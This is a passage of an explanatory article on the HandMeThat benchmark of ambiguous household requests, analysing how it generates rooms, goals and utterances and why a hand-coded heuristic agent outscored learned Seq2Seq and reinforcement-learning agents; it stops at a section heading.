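# Why learned instruction-following agents can fail on ambiguous commands where simple heuristics succeed

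## Instruction-following agents and the ways a command can be ambiguous

An instruction-following agent is a program that carries out commands given in ordinary language, either in a simulated room or through a robot. Researchers have mostly tested these agents on commands that spell out the task, but people at home say things like "hand me that one on the table" and expect the listener to know which one they mean. On HandMeThat, a test built from ambiguous household requests like this, a short hand-written rule did far better than two neural networks, one trained on examples and the other by trial and error. It is not obvious why this happened, or whether ambiguity had much to do with it.

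### What the agent has to do

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) begins with a woman preparing fruit for bottling. She takes some fruit out of the fridge, puts it on the countertop, and asks a robot that has been watching her to hand her "that one on the table". She wants the knife, because her next step is to slice the fruit.

The robot must first ground the command, which means linking its words to particular objects and actions in the room. It must match "table" to one piece of furniture, "on" to a spatial relation, and "hand me" to an action that ends with something in her hand. "That one" narrows down almost nothing, so the robot must choose from everything on the table. It must then plan its actions (walk to the table, pick up the knife, walk back, hand it over) and perform them correctly. A mistake at any of these steps leaves her with the wrong thing or nothing at all, so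 a tester who only counts correct deliveries cannot tell which step failed.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, write the problem down formally. At the moment of the request, time $t'$, the robot has a record $\tau$ of what the person has done so far, the present state of the room $s_{t'}$, and the utterance $u$. It must choose its actions so as to maximise

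$$\sum_{t=t'}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-t'} R(s_{t+1}),$$

where $R$ assigns a reward to each state of the room, $T$ is the last step allowed, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. This is the standard form of a decision problem, apart from one nuisance. Which states earn a reward depends on what the person wants, and nobody tells the robot what she wants. It has to work that out from $\tau$ and $u$.

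### Three kinds of agent

The simplest agent in the comparison is a heuristic agent, which follows a short rule that a person wrote and involves no training. In HandMeThat, the rule is based on people's tendency to ask for more of whatever they have just been handling. Someone who has put three books in a box and asks for "that" probably wants a fourth book. The agent lists every object that fits the request, compares the list with the person's earlier actions and chooses a match. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum gave it the state of every object in the room, the request as a logical formula instead of an English sentence, and a ready-made planner for moving objects. The rule is quite crude, and it would fail for the fruit bottler, who has handled fruit but wants a knife.

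Behaviour cloning trains an agent to copy an expert. The designers collect demonstrations, each one a run of observations $o_t$ paired with the expert's actions $a_t$, and adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. The more probable the network makes the expert's actions, the smaller this sum. HandMeThat's copying agent is a sequence-to-sequence network, or Seq2Seq agent, which reads text and writes the next action as text. Its expert is a search program that plans towards the correct outcome. The demonstrations therefore show the expert fetching the knife, but never why it was the knife. The signal is plentiful, with one correction for each step of each demonstration. But it measures resemblance to the expert, and an agent can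 resemble an expert closely on every step except the one where the choice of object happens.

Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training makes the agent favor actions that led to higher rewards. The example in HandMeThat is the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), which receives text and the currently available actions. For each action $a$, it learns a score $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes that action in state $s$, and it picks the action with the highest score. The environment gives a reward only when the robot has completed the request, so until the agent completes one by luck, sensible and silly actions receive the same reward.

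### When a command counts as ambiguous

Whether an instruction is ambiguous can depend on the surroundings. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of paired kitchen tasks, gives the example "Pick up the cup", which is ambiguous when there are several cups nearby and clear when there is only one. It defines an instruction as ambiguous if, given the state of the surroundings, at least one planning step leaves several choices open and a wrong choice could have bad consequences.

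*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats ambiguity as dependent on both the instruction and the scene, and it separates doubt about the object from doubt about the action. "The cup" leaves the object unclear when several cups are in view, as does "the nice book". "Deal with the cup" leaves the action unclear, since the robot could set the cup upright, move it or throw it away. In another example, a surgeon says "Pass me the vial" when the tray holds both a harmless herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robot decision-making, sensibly counts an instruction as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different actions. It puts infeasible instructions, such as a request for an object that is not there, in a separate category.

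The most important distinction for comparing agents is where, if anywhere, an agent could find the information missing from a command. Sometimes nothing is missing, as when "hand me the knife on the table" is said with only one knife on the table, and the agent only has to ground the command and plan the action.

Often the words of a command fit several candidates, and the context narrows them to one. The room alone may be enough. Wan, Wu and colleagues mention a request for something to clean up a spilled coke, in a setting where the sponge is the only cleaning tool. In other cases, the person's earlier actions show what she means. If she has been putting books into a box and says "Could you pass that from the sofa?", she wants the book on the sofa.

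Even her choice of words can be evidence of what she means. Suppose there are books all over the room, a book and the only coat are on the sofa, and she has a use for both. If she wanted the coat, she could have just asked for the coat. Adding "from the sofa" only helps to tell one book from another, so she means the book. Working out what a speaker means from what she chose to say and leave out is called pragmatic inference.

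Sometimes the available information can't resolve the ambiguity. A picnic needs one more fruit, and any of the several kinds in the fridge would complete the task, but the person happens to want an apple today. An agent that had observed everything and reasoned perfectly could still bring a banana. It can guess from what people usually pick, or it can ask.

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum use sets to make these distinctions. Let $A(m)$ contain every concrete outcome that satisfies what the person means, $A(u)$ every outcome that fits her words, and $A(G)$ every outcome that brings her closer to her goal. If $A(u) = A(m)$, the words are enough to identify what she means. If $A(u)$ is larger but $A(u) \cap A(G) = A(m)$, an agent that has recognised the goal can rule out the wrong outcomes. Pragmatic inference may rule out others. If some wrong outcomes still remain, the agent needs more information.

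The tester partly decides what information an agent can use to interpret a command, so the same command in the same room can be solvable in one test and unsolvable in another. In a real kitchen, "Put the cup on the kitchen table" is clear when it comes just after "Bring me the ceramic cup." Ivanova and colleagues nevertheless count the later request as ambiguous whenever there are several cups around, because they exclude earlier exchanges to compare methods fairly. HandMeThat instead uses the person's earlier actions as the main evidence.

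### Why people leave things out

Speakers are not being careless when they give commands like these. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that conversation is cooperative and that people expect each other to be as informative as the purpose requires and no more. In his examples, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to pass four, rather than two or six, and someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book. A listener who assumes this kind of cooperation can fill gaps. Ivanova and colleagues apply the idea to robots, arguing that a robot should not have to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, and that a person who prefers them unwashed should say so.

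Brevity also saves work for both parties. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes a preference for the speaker to offer a simple noun phrase and the listener to let it pass, with repairs only where necessary. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses "grounding" for the process by which two people establish that they have understood each other. Roboticists use the word for linking words to objects, the sense that matters for these agents.

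Short phrases depend on common ground, which Clark (2025) describes in *Common Ground* as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that people believe they share. Some of it comes from belonging to a community. English speakers, for example, assume that other English speakers know the word "knife". The rest comes from experiences that particular people have shared. Expressions such as "that" and "over there" do not work without these experiences, and "that one on the table" relies on them heavily. Clark thinks that chatbots are poorly equipped to use this kind of common ground because they lack human-like biographies, but a robot that has just watched someone unpack the fridge has at least a little shared experience to use.

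Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, turned the point into mathematics. They measure a listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning $M$ by its entropy,

$$H[M] = -\sum_{m} P(m)\log_2 P(m),$$

which is the average number of bits of information that the listener needs in order to identify the meaning. If the context $C$ is informative about the meaning, then $H[M \mid C] < H[M]$, and an efficient speaker supplies only the smaller amount. With eight equally likely objects on the table, a listener without context needs three bits. If the fruit on the counter rules out all but two of them, one bit will do. A phrase that looks hopelessly vague on paper may be exactly long enough in the kitchen.

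The argument holds only if speaker and listener have similar expectations and are equally able to use the context. The difficulty for artificial agents is meeting this condition. People leave out details that a listener like themselves could infer, so an agent that cannot use the context lacks the information it needs to determine what the request means.

### Reading a success rate

Researchers usually measure an agent by its success rate, the share of episodes (test runs with one room and one request) in which it does what the person meant. An agent with unlimited attempts could inflate this rate by bringing every object in turn until it hit the right one, so Wan, Wu and colleagues allowed a single attempt of four or five steps. Even with one attempt, an agent that guesses between two remaining candidates succeeds half the time. Where nothing available settles the request, a low success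 rate may be the best that anyone can get, so a rate of 30% can be poor on one set of commands and respectable on another.

The number also doesn't reflect the information each agent had. The heuristic agent had privileged information, meaning information that another agent in the comparison lacks. It had a logical formula and direct access to the state of every object. The networks had only text, which averaged 860 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the setting where the agent starts with a description of the whole room.

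Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum also trained the Seq2Seq agent with the subgoal as an extra input. The subgoal is the part of the person's goal that the robot has to take care of, written as a logical formula. In the larger second edition of the benchmark, with the whole room described, this raised the agent's success rate from 28.8% to 67.2% on requests that an agent can settle by recognising the person's goal. The gain was just as large on requests with no ambiguity, from 30.4% to 69.1%. Since those requests had no ambiguity to remove, the formula must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the network a cleaner target than the English sentence did. Even with the formula, the agent failed on nearly a third of the unambiguous requests.

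A learned agent that fails on an ambiguous command may fail because of the ambiguity or for some other reason that ambiguous tests also expose. Ambiguity can cause errors by itself. *VagueBench* (2026) compares agents on explicit and vaguer versions of the same instruction, and with the vaguer versions the agents kept the outline of the task but got details wrong. When the wording was explicit, relevant image regions such as the sink and the cabbage drove their decisions, but when it was vague, the influence spread to countertops and walls. However, a robot policy may also rely on visual shortcuts instead of the words, which *RoboFollow* (2026) is designed to detect, and such a policy can fail even on a clear command.

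If ambiguity is the main reason a learned agent fails, the agent should do well on clear commands and get worse as more of a command's meaning depends on context. If it already does badly on clear commands, the explanation has to start with its training examples, the design of its network, or information that only the heuristic had.

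## HandMeThat: a test built from ambiguous household requests

HandMeThat allows that check because it grades every request by how much context a listener needs. A program generates the room, the household task, and a simulated person's actions and request, so the tester knows what she meant in every episode and can score the robot automatically. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum chose this approach in 2022 because it is hard to collect everyday conversations together with a record of the room around them. The drawback is that the program's formulas determine the ambiguity in the test, and those formulas have some quirks.

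### Inventing a room and a task

The program has 155 categories of object. Sixteen are fixed locations, such as a table, a refrigerator and a swimming pool, and every room has one of each. The program then adds up to three objects from each of the other categories, so an average room has about 230 objects. It places each object at random in one of the places permitted for its category. A fruit, for example, can be on the table, on the countertop, in the refrigerator or in a pan. Many objects have a one in three chance of being dusty, and everything in the refrigerator is frozen.

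Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum compare the result to a typical household. The comparison seems fair for the amount of clutter, but less so for where the objects are. One room that Wan, Wu and colleagues list in full has frozen tea bags in the refrigerator, toothpaste on the toilet and shampoo in the pool.

Next, the program gives the person a goal. The goals come from BEHAVIOR-100, a set of 100 household activities that people wrote out for robot simulations. After removing duplicates and activities that did not fit, Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum had 69 goal templates, which are logical formulas with blanks for types of object. The template for boxing up books is

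$$\exists y\,\big[\text{box}(y) \wedge \forall x\,(\text{[paper product]}(x) \Rightarrow \text{in}(x,y))\big],$$

or in words, "there is a box that contains every paper product of the chosen kind." The program fills the blank with "document", "notebook" or another paper product. Some templates are much longer. The one for packing picnics has eight blanks, for snacks, fruits and drinks that go into three boxes. Filling the blanks in different ways gives more than 300,000 goals.

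A planner then works out a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, about 25 on average. The program cuts the sequence at a random point, after 15 actions on average, and the robot sees only the actions before the cut. Because a planner chooses her actions, the simulated person never dawdles, makes a mistake or changes her mind, and her behavior is unusually easy to interpret in that respect.

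In the room with the frozen tea bags, she takes a document out of the cabinet, carries it to the sofa, puts it into a box there and says, "Please give me the dusty one." The room has more than thirty dusty objects the robot could pick up, including a sock, two briefcases and a mug in the refrigerator, but only one of them is a document.

### Choosing what she wants

At the cut, the program chooses a subgoal $m$, which describes what the person wants the robot to do. In the first version of the benchmark, she can ask it to bring her something, move something to another place, or change an object's state, for instance by cleaning it. A subgoal such as "bring me the knife in the sink" may fit more than one object. As before, $A(m)$ is the set of concrete outcomes that satisfy $m$.

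The program prefers subgoals that save her a lot of work. It measures the usefulness of a subgoal by

$$U_G(s,m) = V_G(s) - \frac{1}{|A(m)|}\sum_{g \in A(m)} V_G(s_g).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the room when she stops, and $V_G(s)$ is the number of actions she still needs to reach her goal $G$. The state $s_g$ is the room after the robot brings about outcome $g$, and $|A(m)|$ is the number of outcomes that fit the description. $U_G(s,m)$ is the average number of actions she saves if the robot picks one of those outcomes at random.

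The program also prefers simple subgoals. It counts the details in the description to get a complexity $c(m)$, and draws a subgoal with probability

$$P(m \mid s,G) \propto \exp\big[\beta_1 U_G(s,m) - \beta_2\, c(m)\big].$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the program computes the right-hand side for every candidate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The constants $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 1.5$ set how much usefulness and simplicity count.

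In an example from Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, a person is slicing apples and putting them into a jar. She needs the knife, which is in the sink with a bowl. Asking for "the knife in the sink" saves her three actions and gives two details, so it scores $3 \times 3 - 1.5 \times 2 = 6$. "The one in the sink" gives only one detail but could mean either object. The knife would save her three actions and the bowl would add one, presumably because she would have to put it down again, so the average saving is one action and the score is $3 \times 1 - 1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. The program is therefore $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, times as likely to choose the first phrase.

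The dataset uses finer-grained costs. In *Supplementary Material for HandMeThat*, Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum assign a cost of 1 to a broad class such as "food", 2 to a narrower one such as "fruit", 3 to an exact category such as "apple", and 1 to every other detail. "The knife in the sink" now has a cost of 4 and scores only 3, so the program is only 4.5 times as likely to choose it as "the one in the sink". If the program chooses the vaguer subgoal, a robot that brings the bowl has done what she "meant", even though the bowl is no use to her. This odd result contradicts the paper's statement that every outcome satisfying $m$ also helps with the goal.

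### Shortening the wish into a request

The program now knows what she wants but still has to choose her words. For this it uses the Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman applied in 2012 to simple language games. The model imagines a speaker who picks her words by thinking about how a listener will take them, and a listener who interprets them by thinking about why the speaker picked them. It starts with a listener $L_0$ who takes words literally, and then alternates between speakers $S_k$ and listeners $L_k$:

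$$P_{L_0}(m \mid u) \propto l(u,m)\,P(m),$$

$$P_{S_k}(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big[\alpha\,\big(\log P_{L_{k-1}}(m \mid u) - \alpha' c(u)\big)\big],$$

$$P_{L_k}(m \mid u) \propto P_{S_k}(u \mid m)\,P(m).$$

The utterance is $u$, and $P(m)$ is the probability that she wants $m$ before she speaks. The literal meaning $l(u,m)$ is 1 if every outcome that satisfies $m$ also fits the words $u$, and 0 otherwise. The cost $c(u)$ is calculated from the same list of values as $c(m)$. The constant $\alpha = 2$ sets how strongly the speaker favours the best phrase, and $\alpha' = 1$ sets how much she cares about brevity. The program runs ten rounds of the recursion, which gives nearly the same result as running it forever, and draws the utterance from the last speaker's probabilities.

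For example, suppose she is equally likely to want the book or the coat, both on the sofa, and can use one of three phrases. "That from the sofa" and "the coat" each have a penalty of 1, and "the book from the sofa" has a penalty of 2. Given "that from the sofa", the literal listener assigns the book a probability of 50%.

The first speaker does better than chance. If she wants the coat, she says "the coat" 80% of the time, because it is just as short and leaves no doubt. If she wants the book, she says "that from the sofa" 65% of the time, because the clearer phrase is longer. A listener who takes this into account and hears "that from the sofa" raises the probability that she wants the book from 50% to 76%. A second round of this reasoning raises it to 94%, and a third to more than 99%.

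The inference depends heavily on how much effort each phrase is assumed to take. With the supplement's values, "the coat" would take 3 and "the book from the sofa" 4, and the listener would get no further than about 52%. A person who wanted the coat would also save effort by mentioning the sofa, so the listener learns almost nothing when she mentions it. A broader word such as "clothing", with a value of 2, would restore some of the inference. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum chose the values to get a good mix of long and short requests, and describe them as the habits of one particular speaker. An agent that does well on HandMeThat has learned to understand that speaker, and other people may leave out different things.

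Finally, the program turns the utterance into English with a few templates. It uses "bring", "hand" or "give", sometimes adds "please" or "can you", and writes "one" when the utterance does not name a type of object. If the shortening removes every detail, the request becomes "Give me that." The whole benchmark uses a vocabulary of 250 words.

### Four levels of difficulty

The hardness levels depend on which outcomes remain possible at each stage of interpretation. Besides $A(m)$, $A(u)$ and $A(G)$, their definitions also use $A(r)$, the set of outcomes that satisfy the subgoal $r$. This is the subgoal that the last listener in the recursion considers most probable after hearing $u$.

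- Level 1: $A(m) = A(u)$. Her words are enough.
- Level 2: $A(m) = A(u) \cap A(G)$. Her words and her goal are enough together.
- Level 3: $A(m) = A(r)$. The listener also has to consider why she chose those words.
- Level 4: $A(m) \subset A(r)$. Even the best interpretation leaves outcomes that she does not want.

An episode belongs to the lowest level whose condition it meets, so the same sentence can belong to any of the four levels, depending on the room and what the person is doing. Suppose the person has been putting books into a box, there are more books on a shelf, and she says, "Give me the one on the sofa." In every row below, she wants a book from the sofa.

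| On the sofa | Her goal | Fits her words, $A(u)$ | Also helps, $A(u) \cap A(G)$ | Best interpretation, $A(r)$ | What she wants, $A(m)$ | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One book | Pack the books | Book | Book | Book | Book | 1 |
| One book, the only coat | Pack the books | Book, coat | Book | Book | Book | 2 |
| One book, the only coat | Pack the books and the coat | Book, coat | Book, coat | Book | Book | 3 |
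| A dusty book, a clean book | Pack the books | Both books | Both books | Both books | Dusty book | 4 |

The level 3 row, like the calculation, assumes that she has one particular thing in mind. The program can also give her the wish "anything on the sofa", which is simpler and just as useful when both objects belong in the box. If that reading is the most probable for the listener, $A(r)$ includes the coat and the episode moves to level 4. The boundary between the two levels therefore depends on the constants and penalties as well as on what a person would notice in the room.

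The dusty book example shows how some level 4 episodes arise. A wish for the dusty book is no more useful to her than a wish for either book, and the extra detail carries a penalty of 1. The program is only $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22, times as likely to choose it as the simpler wish, but over thousands of episodes this will happen quite often. The robot then has to satisfy a preference that she had no reason for and did not mention.

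### How the scoring works

The robot acts by typing commands such as "move to sofa" and "pick up document 2", and the environment describes what happens. In the fully observable setting, the opening text lists every object in the room. In the partially observable setting, it lists only what is at the robot's current location, and the robot has to open containers to see what is inside. After each action, the environment checks whether the robot has achieved the subgoal. The robot gets 100 points for achieving it and loses 1 point for every action, though looking around and checking what it is holding carry no penalty. The episode ends in failure after 40 actions.

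If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of episodes and takes $n$ actions on average when it does, its average score is

$$p\,(100 - n) - 40\,(1 - p).$$

The Seq2Seq agent's published score on fully observable level 1 episodes is easy to check by hand. In the first edition, the agent succeeded in 22.4% of these episodes and took about 4 actions each time. The successes add $0.224 \times 96 = 21.5$ points and the failures subtract $0.776 \times 40 = 31.0$, which gives $-9.5$. The supplement by Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum reports $-9.49$.

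With successes this quick, an agent needs to succeed about 29% of the time just to score zero, so an agent with a negative score may still have succeeded fairly often. The score also does little to discourage guessing. Fetching an object takes about four actions, so a robot could try roughly ten objects before it ran out of time, and if the fifth was right it would still score about 80. Wan, Wu and colleagues rule this out by allowing only one attempt, and Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum likewise let the heuristic agent and their human participants choose only once.

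Scores in the second edition are even harder to compare, because the people and the heuristic agent stop early when they fail, while the learned agents use up their remaining actions. This doesn't affect success rates, but the heuristic agent's level 2 score works out to a loss of about 5 points per failure, compared with 40 in the first edition.

### Why some level 3 requests have no solution

At level 3, an agent that infers the goal and reasons well about the person's words should be able to work out what she wants, but in some episodes it can't. The cause is the term $P(m)$ in the speaker-listener recursion, which Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum set to $P(m \mid s,G)$, conditioning it on her true goal. The simulated speaker therefore talks as if the robot already knew the goal, and leaves out anything such a listener could fill in.

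The real robot has only seen her actions up to the cut. Suppose she is packing a picnic that needs fruit and juice, and so far she has packed only fruit. When she says "Give me the one in the fridge", a listener who knows the goal can rule out the milk. A robot that has watched her pack fruit might guess that a drink comes next, but nothing it has seen favours juice over milk. The episode can still count as level 3, because the program uses the goal to work out the level.

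Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum acknowledge the problem. The proper solution would be to replace the true goal with a probability for each possible goal, which the robot could infer from the person's actions and words, but they found that this took too much computation with so many possible goals. Other researchers have built methods that combine the two kinds of evidence, such as CLIPS, which Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) describe in *CEMIR vs. FISER*. CLIPS takes several plans the person might be following and uses a language model to estimate how likely the instruction would be under each.

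The same problem can affect level 2, although the paper discusses it only for the higher levels. The condition $A(m) = A(u) \cap A(G)$ also uses the true goal, and an episode can meet it even if her actions so far fit several goals. So 100% may be out of reach at level 2. In the first edition, with the whole room described, people succeeded in 20 of 25 episodes at level 2 and 9 of 25 at level 3. Some of the failures were probably their own mistakes, so these numbers are a rough guide to what is achievable, and higher scores may be possible.

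### The second edition

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum later released a second edition to fix two problems. The original training set had only about 120 episodes for each goal template, and some requests, such as the picnic one they cite, were impossible even for people.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Goal templates | 69 | 25 |
| Episodes | 10,000 | 116,146 |
| Requests | Bring, move or change the state of an object | Bring an object |
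| Actions that the goals require | Moving, cleaning, slicing, heating and others | Moving objects only |
| Where the person stops | At a random point | Where her earlier actions point to the next subgoal |
| Spread over the levels | 2,500 episodes at each | Uneven, with about two thirds at level 2 |

The new dataset has about 12 times as many episodes in total. The paper describes it as 40 times larger, which is about right for the number of episodes per goal template. Each episode also has a new label showing which part of the person's goal her request serves. Later researchers could use these labels to train agents to recognise that part of the goal.

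The new rules for where she stops address the picnic problem. If the robot has to know that she is collecting juice, the program should let it see her handle some juice first. But the speaker still assumes that the listener knows the goal, so the rules make unsolvable requests less common without removing their cause. People succeeded in 40% of level 3 episodes in the second edition and 36% in the first, a difference that could easily be chance with samples this small.

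The goals also became simpler. In nine of the 25 templates, the goal is to move one kind of object to one place, such as putting all the books of one kind on a shelf or all the snacks of one kind in the bin. Two of these, "bringing in wood" and "laying tile floors", have the same formula. No goal in this edition involves slicing, so it has no requests like that of the woman who wanted a knife to slice her fruit, in which the person needs a tool that looks nothing like what she has been handling.

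The benchmark's project page, by Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, describes only the first edition, so it helps to check which edition a result comes from. The second edition was still in use in October 2026, when Hosseynzadeh and colleagues sampled 400 episodes from it. They took four episodes for every combination of template and level, for a total of 100 at each level, which kept the most common goals from dominating the results.

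Results are harder to compare between the editions because the number of goals, the amount of data, the types of request, the stopping rules and the mix of levels all changed at once. For example, the Seq2Seq agent did better in the second edition, which Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum attribute to more training data and less ambiguity. But with the whole room described, its success rate also rose from 22.4% to 30.4% at level 1, where requests were unambiguous in both editions. More data could explain that rise, as could having only one type of request to learn.

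## The hand-coded agent and what it was given

The heuristic agent's success rate at level 2 rose from 28.1% in the first edition to 64.0% in the second. The agent learns nothing from data, so a larger training set cannot have caused the improvement. The requests must have become easier for its rule to handle.

### The rule, step by step

The procedure that Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum describe comes down to four steps:

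1. List every outcome that fits the request. This is the set $A(u)$ from the definitions of the hardness levels.
2. Go through the person's actions and note the category of each object she has handled, such as "document" or "apple". Call this set of categories $H$.
3. Choose an outcome whose object belongs to one of those categories, that is, a member of $\{g \in A(u) : \mathrm{category}(g) \in H\}$.
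4. Pass the choice to a planner, which works out how to fetch the object and deliver it.

The limit of one guess works against the agent, since the learned agents could in principle try a second object.

The description leaves out what the agent does when several objects match or when none do, whether recently handled objects count for more, and whether the agent ignores objects that she has already put where she wants them. Some of these details determine whether the rule works.

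### Finding the dusty one

The request "Please give me the dusty one", from the room with the frozen tea bags, shows the rule at its best. Wan, Wu and colleagues print the full contents of the room and the correct answer, so it is possible to follow the rule by hand. As a formula, the request is roughly

$$\exists x\,\big[\text{human-holding}(x) \wedge \text{dusty}(x)\big],$$

or "there is something dusty that the human is holding", which is the state the robot has to bring about.

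That list includes 34 dusty objects that the robot could carry, which leaves out the sofa, the bed and the refrigerator. An agent that picked one of the 34 at random would be right about 3% of the time.

The person has carried only document 0, which she put into box 0. The other two documents in the room are on the sofa. Document 1 is clean and document 2 is dusty, so the rule picks document 2, which is correct. The planner then needs four actions: move to the sofa, pick up the document, move to the person and hand it over.

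The answer depends on what "category" means. The cabinet contains a dusty painting, and HandMeThat's object list puts paintings and documents in the same wider group, "paper product", so there are two matches in that group but only one in the narrow category.

It also depends on details a person would find too obvious to mention, such as what "handled" means. She opened box 0, and all three boxes in the room are dusty. If opening a box counted as handling it, the agent would have four objects to choose from. And if document 0 had been dusty as well, the agent would need to know that she had just put it away and had no reason to want it back.

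The agent brings another document because she has just moved one. It has no list of goals and never infers that she is trying to box up documents.

### The agent's scores and people's scores

The heuristic agent needs the state of the whole room to run, so these success rates are all for the fully observable setting.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic agent, first edition | 94.9% | 28.1% | 12.0% | 17.8% |
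| People, first edition | 92% | 80% | 36% | 16% |
| Heuristic agent, second edition | 100% | 64.0% | 39.2% | 29.2% |
| People, second edition | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |

The rule makes no difference at level 1, because every object that fits the words of the command is a correct answer. The agent would succeed just as often if it ignored the person's actions, so the level 1 score measures its inputs and planner.

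The few failures at this level also seem to come from the planner. The agent succeeded in 94.9% of the 257 level 1 episodes in the first edition's test set, so it failed 13. Exactly 13 of the 257 requests ask the robot to change an object's state, for example by cleaning it, and Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum describe the planner as one for picking things up and putting them down. They don't make the connection themselves, but the agent probably carried out every request its planner could handle. The second edition dropped the requests to change an object's state, and the score rose to 100%.

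The same limitation explains little of the drop at level 2, where 27 of the 249 test requests ask for a change of state. Excluding those requests would raise the agent's success rate only from 28% to 32%. Nearly all of the drop from level 1 to level 2 comes from choosing the wrong object or destination.

The human scores need more caution. The participants were friends and colleagues of the researchers, who told them beforehand which locations, objects and tasks to expect. They used the same text interface as the learned agents and could not ask the simulated person questions, although the environment can answer some.

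In the first edition, the human scores come from 25 episodes per level. At level 2, people succeeded in 20 episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 91%. The heuristic agent scored 28.1%, far below that range, so people were clearly better. They were also better at level 3, where their interval is about 20% to 56% and the agent scored 12.0%. At level 4, people succeeded in 4 episodes, too few to show a difference from the agent.

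The paper doesn't give the number of human episodes for the second edition. It can't be 25 per level, because a 30% success rate would then mean 7.5 successes. All the human success rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests only ten episodes per level. If so, the 80% at level 2 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, a range that includes the agent's 64.0%.

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum call the agent's results on the second edition "comparable to human performance", which is fair for levels 1, 3 and 4. At level 2, people scored 16 percentage points higher, but the sample is too small to tell whether that difference is due to chance.

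People also took the test with only their current location visible, which the heuristic agent could not do. In the first edition, their success rates fell to 76%, 52%, 20% and 8% across the four levels. In the second edition, their success rates were the same as with the whole room described, but they needed about eight actions to succeed instead of four or five. Some of the human failures in the first edition must therefore have come from searching the room, not only from misunderstanding the request.

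The heuristic agent nearly ties at level 3, which is supposed to require pragmatic inference, even though its rule does none. In the earlier example of the book and the coat, her wording points to the book, but the agent brings it only because she has been handling books. The hardness levels don't account for this way of reaching the right answer, so a good score at level 3 is weak evidence that an agent understands why people choose their words.

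### What the agent's inputs were worth

In the fully observable setting, the term "privileged information" is only partly accurate for the heuristic agent's object states, formula and planner, because it suggests that the agent knew things the networks did not.

The networks' opening text also lists the objects in the room, where each one is, and whether it is dusty, frozen or closed. The hand-coded agent had much the same facts in a form that a program can search directly, while the networks got a detail such as "dusty document 2" as a few words in a long text.

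The formula similarly represents what the person said, with all its ambiguity, so "the dusty one" still fits 34 objects. Since the benchmark produces its English from a few templates, a short program could probably turn most requests back into formulas. The subgoal that the Seq2Seq agent received in some experiments reveals far more. In the example, it would be something like "the dusty document".

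The planner works out the agent's actions, so the agent doesn't have to learn that it must open a refrigerator before taking out the milk, or walk back to the person afterwards. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum state that the agent's only decision is which object to choose. The networks had to choose the object and also get every action right.

These advantages helped the heuristic agent a great deal. On unambiguous requests in the first edition, it succeeded 94.9% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the Seq2Seq agent. The rule has no effect on these requests, so it can't explain any of the difference.

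The rule's contribution at the other levels is harder to work out. The obvious control would be an agent with the same inputs and planner that picks at random from the objects that fit the request. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum included a random agent, but it chooses random actions instead of random objects. It almost never succeeded, which mostly shows that random actions rarely fetch the right object. An agent that picked randomly among the fitting objects would succeed about 3% of the time on "the dusty one", but half the time on a request that fits two objects, one of them correct. Without knowing how many objects each request fits, there is no way to tell how much of the 64.0% is due to the rule.

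The agent had another advantage besides its inputs. The same people wrote its rule and the simulated person, so they knew what sort of goals she would have, while the networks had to discover any such pattern from examples.

### Why the second edition suits the rule

The goal formulas suggest that the rule fits the second edition especially well. This is an inference from how the benchmark works, and Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum do not make the argument.

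Wan, Wu and colleagues list the 25 goals of the second edition in plain English. In 24 of them, the person has to put all the objects of one or more kinds in a particular place, such as all the snacks of one kind in the bin, or all the pencils on the table and all the notebooks in the cabinet. Once she has moved one pencil, she needs to move every other pencil in the room, so "bring another of the same" nearly restates the goal. The exception is "installing alarms", which needs an electrical device on the table, another on the countertop and a third on the sofa.

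Many first-edition goals have a different form. Packing a picnic takes one each of several kinds of snack, fruit and drink. After she has packed an apple, she has no use for a second one, but that is the object the rule favours. The rule also fits cleaning and slicing goals poorly, because she may need a tool. The second edition has none of these goals.

When she stops also matters. Suppose she is thawing food and has to put three bananas, three carrots and three eggs in the sink. If she stops after moving one banana, eight objects remain, two of them bananas. If she is equally likely to ask for any of the eight, the rule favours the right kind only a quarter of the time. The second edition's stopping rules are meant to prevent such cases. For goals of this form, the simplest clue to her next request is which kind of object she has already started moving, and the rule uses that clue.

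The human scores give some support to this explanation. If the second edition had become easier for everyone, people should have improved along with the rule. At level 2, people scored 80% in both editions, while the rule's success rate more than doubled. At level 3, their score rose from 36% to 40%, while the rule's rose from 12.0% to 39.2%. The human samples are small, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

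A competing explanation is that the requests to move something were removed. They made up 122 of the first edition's 249 level 2 test requests, and they can leave out the destination as well as the object, as in "Put it over there." The rule as described is for choosing objects, so removing these requests would have helped it even if the goals had stayed the same.

### Where the rule has to fail

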